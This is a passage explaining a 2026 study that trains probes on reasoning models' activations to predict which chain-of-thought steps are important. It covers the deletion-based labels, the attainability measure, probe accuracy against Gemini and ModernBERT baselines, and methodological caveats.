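Macar and colleagues think resampling takes too much computation to be used for monitoring a model while it runs. Predicting a step's importance from the model's activations (its internal state) would take much less. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), using five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. Each step in their study is roughly a sentence.

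They define importance by deletion. Changing one step at a time rarely affected the answer, since the rest of the trace usually contained enough information, so they looked for a small set of steps that meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** with only these steps, at least four out of five forced answers are correct.
- **Attainability:** the model finds the shortened text reasonably probable.

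They measure attainability with perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

```
attainability = 1 − (PPL(kept steps) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(direct answer) − PPL(full trace))
```

The score must be at least 0.8. For example, if the full trace has a perplexity of 2 and an immediate answer has a perplexity of 12, the kept steps can have a perplexity of at most 4. This minimum prevents the method from keeping only a sentence that gives the answer.

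To find the set, Nikankin and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each step influences later ones, then trace this influence back from the last step they need. They label steps outside this chain "removable". They then try to delete the steps in the chain, starting with the least influential, and label those that remain "important". Steps deleted in this second stage get no label.

The steps left after gradient-guided deletion made up 18.0% to 30.8% of the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Random deletion left 21.8% to 33.4%, and deletion guided by Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking left 31.4% to 42.5%. Gradients left less than random deletion in nine of ten comparisons, but usually by only a few percentage points. Random deletion had an advantage because it could try every step. Still, its results suggest that different small sets of steps can be sufficient, so whether a step counts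 as important depends partly on the order of deletion.

#### How accurate the predictions are

Nikankin and colleagues then trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict the labels from a step's activations. They averaged the activations over the step's tokens and combined those from all layers. Half of the steps were important, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
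|---|---|
| Activations, with the preceding text | 80% to 84% |
| Activations, from the step alone | 57% to 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 60% or less |

Classifiers based on word frequencies or sentence embeddings did worse than the full probe, as did ModernBERT, a separate language model fine-tuned for the task. Gemini did badly even with the complete trace. The probe used only the text up to the step, so it could predict the step's importance before the model wrote the steps that would use its result.

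The comparison with Gemini is somewhat unfair, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled steps and Gemini had only a written definition. ModernBERT is a better baseline because it was also trained on the labels. The probe's accuracy may also be slightly overstated. Nikankin and colleagues report the best result over 30 rounds of training, and they appear to have split the data by step, so steps from one trace could be in both the training and test data. They also excluded steps of intermediate importance, which are probably the hardest to classify.

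They checked whether the probe had only learned to reproduce the gradient ranking. When the labels came from random deletion instead, accuracy was still 75% to 83%, so the signal doesn't depend on gradients. Probes on one model's activations also predicted the labels for a second model's traces about as accurately as probes on the second model's own activations, so the information must be available from the text to any model that processes it well enough. The results show that activations make this information easier to extract, but not that a model has private information about which of its steps matter.

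The labels also measure something different from counterfactual importance. Without sentence 13, the base-16 trace would still contain everything needed to reach the answer, 19, as long as the decimal conversion remained. This method might label sentence 13 removable, although resampling ranks it first. In a random sample of GPT-OSS-20B's important steps, most are equations or intermediate results. A probe for decisions like the one in sentence 13 would need labels from rollouts, which Nikankin and colleagues did not collect.
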